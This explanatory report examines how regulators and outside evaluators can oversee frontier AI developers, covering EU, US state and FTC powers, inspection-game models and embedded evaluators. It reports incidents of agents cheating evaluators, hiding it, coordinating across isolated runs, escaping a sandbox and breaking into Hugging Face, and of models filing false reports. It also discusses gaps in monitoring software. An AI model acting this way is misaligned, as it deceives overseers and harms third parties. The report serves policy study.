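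Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents were in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

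This interpretation would affect the hypothetical training run more than anything in Articles 90 to 93. While the copies of the model were only writing notes, the Commission would treat the run as testing and not intervene. If the copies broke into a European company's server in week six, the Act would apply. The law does not require the Commission to suspect a breach before it acts, but by the official's account the Commission would still wait until the model had escaped. A court might well interpret the Act more broadly or more narrowly.

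### State laws in the United States

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Even if they are not suspected of wrongdoing, these companies must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

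SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into another company's server but hurt nobody.

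Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. But the law doesn't give any agency the power to test models or inspect offices, so the state would have to learn of most violations from the company, a whistleblower or the press.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach but requires developers to report incidents sooner, within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

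Unlike the other two laws, Illinois' SB 315 requires outside audits. These start in 2028 and take place every year, whether or not anything has happened to prompt one. But an auditor who visited on one random day would have only about an 8% chance (4 in 52) of finding the agents' notes before the company cleared them. Examining the past year's records would work better, if the company had kept them. The developer also hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial reason not to be too strict.

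Two California bills from 2025 addressed who these auditors should be. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. It also proposed a public channel for reporting misconduct by auditors. Neither bill required a suspected violation before an audit.

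### The FTC's two powers

Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order companies to answer questions for a general study of an industry, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In January 2024, it issued such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI after a 3–0 vote by its commissioners. The FTC asked about three investment partnerships, including who had governance rights and how the partners made decisions about product releases. The companies had 45 days to respond. A company that fails to file its answers can face a daily fine.

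For its 2026 probe, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, in mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an unnamed source, reports that the demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and that the agency also plans to seek testimony from senior executives.

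The FTC uses civil investigative demands to investigate possible lawbreaking. It must describe the conduct it is investigating and identify the law that may apply. It needs reason to believe that the recipient has relevant material, but not evidence that the recipient broke that law, so it can also send demands to third parties, as Axios' source expects it to do. When the agency confirmed the probe, it did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

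A company can petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court. This gives developers a better chance to object than Article 91 does. But the FTC's authority is less suited to monitoring AI developers because it covers unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers. The agency can easily ask whether a company's marketing matched its safeguards, but it would find it harder to justify an inquiry into a strange training run that no customer had heard about.

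### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 gives the government no new legal power. President Trump called its voluntary principles "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The administration wants signatories to adopt internal controls and external reviews. If a signatory cancelled its review, the government could complain publicly but could not penalize it under the Accord.

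On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group has 120 days to make recommendations, so its deadline is in February 2027. Clayton had already argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Preventing overregulation is also part of the group's charter.

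Within two weeks the Force was using firmer language. Anthropic had told the government that its models, during testing, had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website and sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. The Force replied that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional", according to RMF24's Polish-language article *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

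UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that the statement did not identify any penalty or explain how the government would check compliance. A day later, Clayton said that a reporting process was a priority for the Force, and MeriTalk reports that the Force was still considering mandatory reporting. Companies have strong practical reasons to obey a director of national intelligence, but the requirement looks like a political demand rather than a legal duty. It would also apply only after an incident.

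### Mandatory tests or certified auditors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for much stronger federal powers in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic had supported transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the serious risks would take. In his view, a detailed law might have required pointless tests and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify rules like those for aircraft.

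Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold, even if the developer had a good record. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up the other risks. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, with protections against political favouritism. The testers could be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

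Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wants the government to regulate AI companies rather than models. He set out his plan in *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, shortly before he took a job at OpenAI. Private auditors certified by the government would check whether each developer follows its own safety framework and examine how it governs the use of AI to build better AI. The government could make certification compulsory, or reward it with protection from some lawsuits or access to public contracts.

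Ball prefers private auditors because they could pay enough to attract technical experts and could buy computing power quickly. They might also develop continuous audits with the help of AI, and foreign governments might trust them more than an American agency. He wrote after an executive order set up a supposedly voluntary testing programme, which he thought had become a licensing system in practice. He also thought nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

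His reasons for regulating companies are also objections to Amodei's plan. Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Models may soon change every day or differ between users, which would make it hard to define what the tester had approved. Some dangers come from models that a company uses internally and never releases.

Under Ball's plan, a company could write itself an easy framework and pass the audit. Ball accepts this criticism as legitimate. He answers that the leading developers are currently best placed to write safety standards, and that auditors working inside several companies would learn enough to improve them. This is plausible over a few years, but it offers less protection in the meantime. A reader commented on the essay that auditing cannot settle disagreements over what counts as safe when the real dispute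 is about who has the right to decide.

The hypothetical run shows a weakness in each plan. Amodei's tests would probably come too late if they were done shortly before release, because the notes would be gone. An auditor who checked only the company's framework would find no violation, because it does not mention shared notes. Ball's wider examination of how the company uses AI in its own research would have a better chance of finding the notes, particularly if it were continuous. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a discussion draft in Congress, called the Great American AI Act, which Ball considered very close to his proposal.

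### The powers compared

In this table, "routine" includes any demand a regulator can make without evidence against the developer, even one with no fixed schedule. None of the existing powers is designed to be continuous.

| Power | Who decides | What starts it | Penalty or consequence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU information request | European Commission | A need for information to assess compliance | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Routine |
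| EU scientific panel alert | Majority of the panel | Reason to suspect a risk, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | None by itself; may lead to an investigation | Suspicion-based, but without a suspected breach |
| EU model evaluation | AI Office, after consulting the board | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Same maximum fine for refusing access | Routine; can follow an alert |
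| EU risk-reduction measures | European Commission | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | Same maximum fine for ignoring them | Suspicion-based, but without a suspected breach |
| EU interim measures | European Commission | Urgency and a *prima facie* infringement | Model kept off the market | Suspicion-based |
| California SB 53 | Duties set by statute; attorney general enforces | Publication duties, regular summaries, incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Routine, plus incident reports |
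| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Duties set by statute; state enforces | Publication duties, incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Routine, plus incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 audit (from 2028) | Developer hires the auditor | The calendar | Depends on state enforcement | Routine |
| FTC section 6(b) study | FTC commissioners | Interest in an industry | Daily fine for failing to file | Routine |
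| FTC civil investigative demand | FTC | Investigation of possible lawbreaking | Court order, then contempt | Suspicion-based, though the recipient need not be the suspect |
| White House Accord | The companies | Voluntary commitment | None in law | Routine, if companies carry it out |
| Amodei's proposed tests | Third-party tester, then government | Computing threshold | Government can block the model | Routine |
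| Ball's proposed audits | Certified private auditor | Certification | Loss of certification | Routine, possibly continuous |

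## Whether oversight should reach lawful activity

Regulators can already question AI developers without suspecting them of wrongdoing, and in the EU they can test the models too. It is harder to settle whether they should. An inspection takes up staff time and exposes a company's secrets even if the company has broken no rule. If most companies obey the rules, most inspections made without suspicion will be of companies that did nothing wrong.

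Inspectors may examine lawful activity to find violations, which can mean inspecting many innocent companies. They may also be concerned about the lawful activity itself, because it could be dangerous. Economists have studied the search for violations with models and field trials, which help show when requiring suspicion before an inspection lets too many violations through. This research is less useful for deciding whether to monitor conduct that no rule forbids.

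### Reasons to wait for evidence

Some of an AI developer's most valuable secrets are short, and an inspector who reads one cannot forget it. A better way of scoring an agent's work, for example, might fit in a paragraph. If inspections require suspicion of a violation, a company that follows the rules also protects its secrets, which gives it another reason to comply.

Researchers also need room to try odd ideas and be wrong about them. Suppose an engineer on the hypothetical training run wants to warn colleagues about the agents' notes. If she expects a regulator to read her message, she may soften it or raise the problem in person instead. The regulator would then lose some of the evidence that monitoring was meant to collect. Most studies of this effect look at people who fear government surveillance, so any estimate of its size inside AI companies is a guess.

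A third worry is that an official who may look through everything can pick a company first and find the offence afterwards. A large company with vaguely worded duties has probably breached one of them somewhere. Requiring suspicion before a search makes the official say in advance what the search should find. But choosing the company and the week by lottery, as could be done under the inspection warrants that US courts allow, also stops officials from singling out a company. The search still needs a limit on what the inspector may open.

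An agency can also use suspicion to decide where to spend its time. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer modelled how the US Environmental Protection Agency enforces air-pollution rules. The agency labels repeat offenders high-priority violators and fines them heavily. In their model, ending this harsher treatment would increase pollution damage by 164% if fines stayed the same, and the agency would have to raise fines by 519% to keep damage constant. These results depend on the agency knowing who has offended before. AI regulators are new and have almost no such records.

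### Reasons to look without it

Some violations leave no sign that an outsider could see. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but they built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. Until the agents reached another company's systems, a regulator who needed evidence would probably have had none.

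This example is weaker than it looks because OpenAI's own engineers saw the traffic in May and missed its significance, and an inspector might have too.

Rules also come late, because legislators usually write them after somebody has understood the danger, and AI companies find new dangers faster than legislatures can respond. The agents' notes in the hypothetical run are an example. But this argument for overseeing lawful activity has no obvious limit, since almost any lawful activity might turn out to be dangerous, including a conversation between two researchers. Anyone who relies on it should have to name the danger and a specific activity, such as "training runs in which agents can write to one another", rather than just "research".

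The third reason is that regulators need to know what is normal. Suppose seven of ten developers have folders full of agents' guesses about the scoring program, and none of their agents has ever escaped. Such a folder is then a poor warning sign, but it would deserve attention if only one company had one. A regulator that visits companies only after accidents cannot tell these situations apart, because it has never seen the companies where nothing went wrong. However, it could learn most of this from a questionnaire, without reading anyone's messages. The need for a baseline therefore justifies asking every company some questions but not having permanent access to all of them.

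### The inspection game

Researchers have applied game theory's standard model of inspection to arms control, tax audits, fare-dodging and pollution (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*). In the model's simplest form, a developer decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to visit, neither knowing the other's choice.

An undetected violation is worth g to the developer. A developer who gets caught loses F and keeps none of the gain. Each visit costs the inspector c. A violation that the inspector misses causes a loss of L. For now, we assume that a visit always finds the violation in time to prevent that loss.

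| | Developer obeys | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | Inspector −c, developer 0 | Inspector −c, developer −F |
| **Inspector stays away** | Inspector 0, developer 0 | Inspector −L, developer +g |

Let p be the chance of a visit. A developer who breaks the rule expects (1 − p) × g − p × F, and one who obeys it gets nothing. Breaking the rule stops paying when p × F is larger than (1 − p) × g, which rearranges to:

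p > g / (g + F)

With g = 10 and F = 90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. A violation brings an expected gain of 5 if the chance of a visit is 5%, and an expected loss of 5 if the chance is 15%. Inspections can therefore deter violations without evidence against anyone, and a company that nobody suspects has the same reason to behave as one with a bad record.

The larger the penalty, the less often a regulator has to catch violations to deter them. Suppose skipping a safety test saved a developer $10 million, and getting caught meant only losing that saving and paying SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. California would have to catch the developer 91% of the time to make skipping the test unprofitable. In the EU, where the maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, the required rate for a violation worth €10 million would be 1.6%. The Commission may well impose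 less than the maximum, and a developer in either place would also lose customers and reputation, so the real rates are probably closer together.

The inspector has a decision to make as well. If the inspector visited all the time, the developer would obey, the visits would find nothing, and the inspector would be tempted to save the money. Once the visits stopped, violations would pay again. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, both are unpredictable. Let q be the chance that the developer violates. Staying away then costs the inspector q × L on average and visiting costs c, so the two are equally good when:

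q = c / L

If a visit costs 1 and a missed violation costs 50, the developer violates the rules 2% of the time. Cheaper inspections lower that rate. A higher penalty F does not change it, because the inspector responds by visiting less often.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in the training of AI models. One model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. Stronger penalties can deter bad answers but also weaken the auditor's incentive to check.

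They also penalize the auditor for checking an answer that turns out to be fine. If this penalty is f, and catching a violation is worth L to the inspector, the violation rate becomes (c + f) / (L + f). With f = 5 in the example above, the rate rises from 2% to about 11%. Violations would rise in much the same way if a government embarrassed its inspectors after every visit that found nothing, or if a court treated such a visit as proof that the suspicion had been unfounded.

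People do not follow the formulas closely. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015), participants played employers, who could inspect, and employees, who could shirk. The model predicted that employers would inspect 75% of the time and that employees would shirk 75% of the time. Employers inspected 70% of the time, but employees shirked only about 46% of the time. Shirking fell to 29% when employers could also punish or reward employees after an inspection, and to 15% when they could give rewards without inspecting first.

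*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014), which reports an earlier experiment, found that fines do deter people, so the absence of F from the model's prediction does not mean that fines have no effect in practice. If the inspector keeps the fine, the model itself predicts q = c / (L + F), so higher fines reduce violations. Developers may also behave better than their narrow interests suggest, but an AI company under commercial pressure has far more at stake than a volunteer in a laboratory.

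### Promising to visit

An inspector can do better than in equilibrium by announcing a visiting rate and sticking to it. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this leadership in *Inspection games* (2002). In the numerical example, if a statute fixes the chance of a visit just above 10%, the developer obeys and the inspector loses a little over 0.1 per period on visits. Without this commitment, the inspector's average loss in equilibrium is 1, about ten times as much.

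A promise to inspect is hard to keep when the inspections find nothing. After a few years of clean reports, a finance ministry will ask why the agency still makes the visits. A statute that requires them can protect them from this pressure. If the agency may inspect only on suspicion, it cannot keep the promise, because nearly every visit needed to keep it would be to a company with no evidence against it. This is the best argument for routine inspection when violations leave few signs.

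The developer must not be able to tell when the visits have run out. Von Stengel studied an inspector who has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, and an inspected party who counts them. An inspector who commits to a strategy in advance can keep the other side compliant as long as visits remain. After the last one, a violator can break the rule in every remaining period without risk. An annual audit is the clearest case of this weakness, unless the auditor also checks the records since the previous visit. An inspector who decides at random each quarter whether to visit avoids the problem, because a visit this quarter does not make one less likely in the next.

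In von Stengel's model, the inspector's best schedule depends on how many visits and periods are left and how harsh the penalty is, but not on whether the inspected party has already broken the rules undetected. An inspector could therefore plan visits well without knowing who has broken the rules.

### When too few violations raise suspicion

Under a suspicion trigger, p is the chance that a violation leaves a sign and that someone reports it, so the inspector no longer chooses p. A developer can lower that chance by keeping fewer records or discouraging staff from talking to outsiders, and either may be easier than obeying the rule.

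An invented example shows how much it can matter whether an agency inspects at random or only after a tip. A developer is breaking a rule and will continue for two years, or eight quarters. One agency inspects at random, with a probability of 0.25 each quarter. Another inspects only after a tip, and the probability of a tip is 0.05 each quarter. Either agency's inspection has a 0.6 probability of finding the breach.

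The random inspector has a 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 chance of catching the developer in any quarter, and a chance of 1 − 0.85<sup>8</sup>, or 73%, of catching it at least once in eight quarters. The agency that waits for tips has a 0.03 chance in any quarter and a chance of 1 − 0.97<sup>8</sup>, or 22%, over eight quarters. The last column below uses the earlier values of g = 10 and F = 90 to show whether the developer would gain from a violation lasting a single quarter.

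| Rule for starting an inspection | Chance of detection per quarter | Chance within eight quarters | Expected result for a one-quarter violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 0.25 a quarter | 15% | 73% | Loss of 5 |
| Tip only, 0.05 a quarter | 3% | 22% | Gain of 7 |
| Tip only, and a tip always leads to the breach | 5% | 34% | Gain of 5 |
| Random visits and tips together | 18% | 79% | Loss of about 8 |

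A tip often tells the inspector where to look, so a comparison that gives both agencies the same chance of success slightly understates the value of tips. But even if every tip led the inspector to the breach, the gain from the violation would still exceed the expected penalty. With the original tip rate and a 0.6 chance of success, the penalty would have to rise from 90 to more than 320 to make the violation unprofitable.

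How well a suspicion trigger works depends on how often tips arrive. If the chance of a tip were 25% each quarter, the trigger would do as well as random visits and would leave innocent companies alone. Governments can increase the number of tips by protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents, so anyone who favours a suspicion trigger for AI developers has good reason to support both measures.

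Random visits also waste effort on companies that are obeying the rule. Suppose an agency visits ten developers at random and one of them is breaking the rule. Over two years, the agency makes about 20 visits, 18 of them to companies that are obeying it. That much wasted effort would be absurd for catching a late form, but it seems justified for catching a lapse that could let agents break into other companies' systems again.

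The quality of visits also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to audits under India's data-protection rules. An auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls, and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of catching any given fault. Three annual audits raise this to 69%. The book recommends better detection and better-chosen samples over more auditors. In the invented example, an inspector who found the breach 90% of the time instead of 60% would have an 87% chance of catching the developer within two years.

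The formula assumes that each visit is an independent chance to find a problem. That may be wrong for AI developers, because an inspector who does not know that a shared folder matters will overlook it on all eight visits.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends auditing AI agents when warning signs appear, and also continuing random audits so that agents cannot learn to behave only when they expect scrutiny. The same reasoning applies to companies.

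### Screening thousands of people for a few offenders

The arithmetic is very different when a company monitors people. In another hypothetical case, an AI developer uses software to screen 5,000 employees, five of whom have broken a confidentiality rule. The software flags 90% of those who broke the rule and 1% of those who did not.

If a company screens 5,000 employees, five of whom are offenders, with software that flags 90% of offenders and 1% of innocent employees, it will flag 4.5 offenders and about 50 innocent people on average. Only about 8% of the people flagged are offenders. Innocent employees outnumber offenders by 999 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false positives than true ones. If the company repeated the screening every month and each month's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 570 employees in a year.

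The clearest advantage of a suspicion trigger is that evidence gathered beforehand narrows the group to be searched, so each flag is more likely to be right. Suppose access logs show that only 50 people opened the leaked files, and all five offenders are among them. If the company screens only these 50, it gets about five flags, and 91% of them are right.

The harm a false positive does depends on how the overseer responds to it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes that a weak flag on an AI agent should lead only to closer scrutiny, and that sanctions should require high confidence. People deserve at least as much care, so a flag that is right 8% of the time might justify a second look at an access log, but not a demand to unlock someone's phone.

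The base-rate problem hardly arises with companies, because there are only a few frontier developers. At a 1% false positive rate, an agency that screened ten innocent developers would wrongly flag one about once in every ten rounds. The problem does arise with the records of AI agents, but there it mostly creates extra work. In Anthropic's scan of 141,000 test transcripts, a tool with the same rate would have flagged about 1,400 harmless ones, which someone would have had to read, but no innocent person would have been interrogated.

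### Random safety inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Each business had a single site and at least ten employees, and each matched pair came from the same industry and region of the state.

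Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that workplace inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. There was some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers used insurance claims, not the companies' own injury logs. Inspectors often make a company keep better logs, so its recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. A regulator who judged AI oversight by the number of incidents companies report would have the same problem.

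The researchers found no sign that inspections drove companies out of business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, against 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, with a margin of error from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. "No detectable job loss" is a fair title, although a moderate loss of sales could have gone undetected.

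A US Department of Labor review of the study rated its causal evidence as "moderate". The inspecting agency had drawn its targets at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they built their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen businesses they visited. The result is still fairly convincing because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

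The study shows that inspecting a company without evidence against it can make the company safer. The researchers did not examine whether random visits work better than visits after a complaint. About half of US safety inspections follow complaints or accidents. Levine explained that the effect of these inspections is hard to measure because injuries usually fall after a sudden spike anyway, so an inspector who arrives just after the spike will appear to have helped. The researchers also did not measure whether the threat of a visit made other businesses more careful, the effect that the inspection game describes.

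### Extra pollution inspections in Gujarat

A trial in India was less encouraging. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) describe working with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat to increase inspections of industrial plants. The trial covered 960 heavily polluting plants in three districts, according to a project summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. The researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to receive extra inspections and left 479 under the usual regime. Each plant in the first group was due one visit in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three visits a year. The regulator could not choose which of these plants got the extra visits.

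Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* describes how roughly doubling the number of inspections improved compliance only slightly. Plants that would have been just above the legal limit moved to just below it, but there were no large reductions elsewhere. The regulator found as many plants at five or ten times the limit in the comparison group as it did with the extra visits, because it was already visiting those plants often. When it could choose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times.

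Duflo and colleagues then used a model based on the trial's data to simulate what would have happened if the regulator had chosen the extra visits itself. In the simulation, those visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. No group of plants in the trial received extra visits that the regulator had chosen.

The regulator could inspect any plant without evidence of a breach, and it used rough information to decide which plants to inspect more often, so this result does not show that inspections should depend on suspicion triggers. The researchers judged that information to be poor and thought that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

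The inspection game helps explain why the random visits did so little. The regulator punished only extreme polluters, sometimes by shutting them down. Microeconomic Insights notes that an average plant would escape punishment even if the regulator inspected it every day. The penalty F for such a plant is close to zero, so the inspection rate needed to deter it, g / (g + F), is close to 100%, and doubling the visits would barely change its behavior. In California, by contrast, the agency enforced its rules against ordinary employers.

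A lottery is the best protection against an official with a grudge, but in the Gujarat trial it was a poor way to find the worst polluters. Officials found them by using their discretion, which also gives them room to pursue their own goals, a danger that J-PAL mentions. An agency could keep some of the benefits of both by using a lottery for a minimum number of visits to every company and requiring written reasons for any extra visits. As with event-based assessments, the reasons need not amount to evidence of a breach.

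### From factories to a handful of AI developers

An agency overseeing ten developers instead of 960 plants can visit every company. It must still choose between random and targeted inspection within each one, because a developer may have hundreds of training runs and far more records than anyone can read. The Gujarat result suggests that inspectors should use their judgement to choose which runs to examine, provided they know something about those runs. At present they know less about AI training than Gujarat's regulator knew about its factories, so some random sampling would be worthwhile for the information alone.

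Short inspections are a poor model for overseeing AI developers. In Gujarat, a pollution inspection lasted about half an hour, and regulators had to judge a plant's whole year from a couple of them. An AI inspector who spent a day with a developer would have a similarly limited view. Microeconomic Insights suggests meters that send readings directly to the regulator, but warns that India's pollution limits were written for in-person inspections and that the law might have to change before officials could punish anyone based on meter readings. An automatic feed of an AI developer's training logs would raise the same legal question and a harder technical one, because nobody has agreed which number in the logs to treat as the equivalent of emissions.

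Researchers are unlikely to repeat the California study with AI companies. The study could detect a 9% change in injuries because it covered 818 businesses in dangerous industries, where injuries are common. A study of ten AI developers with a serious incident every few years could not detect a change of that size. Regulators will have to rely on reasoning from other industries and close study of individual cases, and acknowledge that the size of the benefit is unknown.

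Of the lessons from Gujarat, the one about penalties applies best to AI developers. Inspecting plants more often did little there because most violators would not be penalized for what inspectors found. A developer with a loosely worded safety framework would likewise have no penalty to fear, however often it was inspected.

For conduct that no rule forbids, the penalty F is zero, so the threshold g / (g + F) is 100%, and even a certain inspection does not make the conduct unprofitable. An inspector who reads the agents' notes in the hypothetical run cannot deter anyone from keeping them, but can tell the engineers what similar notes led to at another company, or tell legislators that they need a new rule. Levine thought that information from inspectors and greater awareness of safety after a visit might explain part of the improvement in California. If so, visits could do some good even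 where there is nothing to punish, though the study did not separate these effects from the fear of a fine.

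## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Government inspectors have worked inside banks and nuclear power plants for decades. The law gives them standing access, so they can read a loan file or walk through a reactor building without first suspecting a violation. In 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators in under contract. A contract can open as much lawful activity to inspection as a statute can, but the company helps write the contract and may be able to end it.

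### Resident inspectors at banks and nuclear plants

American regulators station examiners at the largest banks. The statute on national banks lets an examiner look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Much of the conduct examiners review is lawful. For example, a bank can hold a dangerous number of similar loans without breaking a rule, and an examiner who notices can press it to hold fewer. The public rarely hears about this because examination reports and ratings are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them. One reason for the confidentiality is that news of a bad rating could start a run on the bank.

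The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, keeps resident inspectors at operating power plants. Its rules require the owner to give them an office and the same immediate access as regular plant employees. Staff may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports but withholds security details and trade secrets.

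The publication terms for embedded evaluators are closer to those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission than to those of bank examiners, the comparison AI companies usually make. Embedded evaluators cannot fine a company or order it to change anything, so most of their influence comes from being able to publish.

Inspectors who work beside the same people every day may come to share their view of what is normal. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. Staff told him that examiners deferred too readily to the banks and were slow to object. This testimony comes from one regulator just after the crisis, so it does not show how common capture is or whether inspectors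 who only visit avoid it.

### METR's pilot at Anthropic

METR worked with AI companies for years under informal arrangements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes it as saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it some non-public access and computing credits but had made no formal commitments. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies supplied their most capable internal models and described how they monitored the models' use. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one.

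The three-week pilot at Anthropic in March went further because it tested the company's live monitoring software. The METR employee found gaps in what the software covered and ways to mislead it. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's account does not mention any test of what happened after the software raised an alarm, which matters because an alarm is of little use if nobody reads it in time.

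### The Hugging Face incident and the six-day inquiry

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's public service. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that should have kept them off the internet. They got out while trying to cheat on the test, according to Tom's Guide. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. METR later reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

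OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack because the software that reads agents' reasoning did not run on those tests. The company has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic goes unmonitored, but even that small share can include the most dangerous work.

OpenAI let METR investigate at its offices in July and August, together with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work to examine, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. A person reading one entry every five seconds for 40 hours a week would need about 42 weeks to read them all. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and the computing cost roughly $400,000.

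The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and some transcripts did not match what the agents had done. But the investigators could ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved too limited. Investigators working remotely could have asked for the same things, though probably with more delay.

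### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September, Amodei promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to bring evaluators into Anthropic permanently. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his commitment to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day.

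Anthropic and OpenAI also promised that evaluators would control their own findings. But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that, according to two people familiar with the negotiations, both companies still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic had reportedly softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

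On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work with access similar to that of its own staff (Reuters, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and will separately test the company's monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests of whether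 its models behave as intended.

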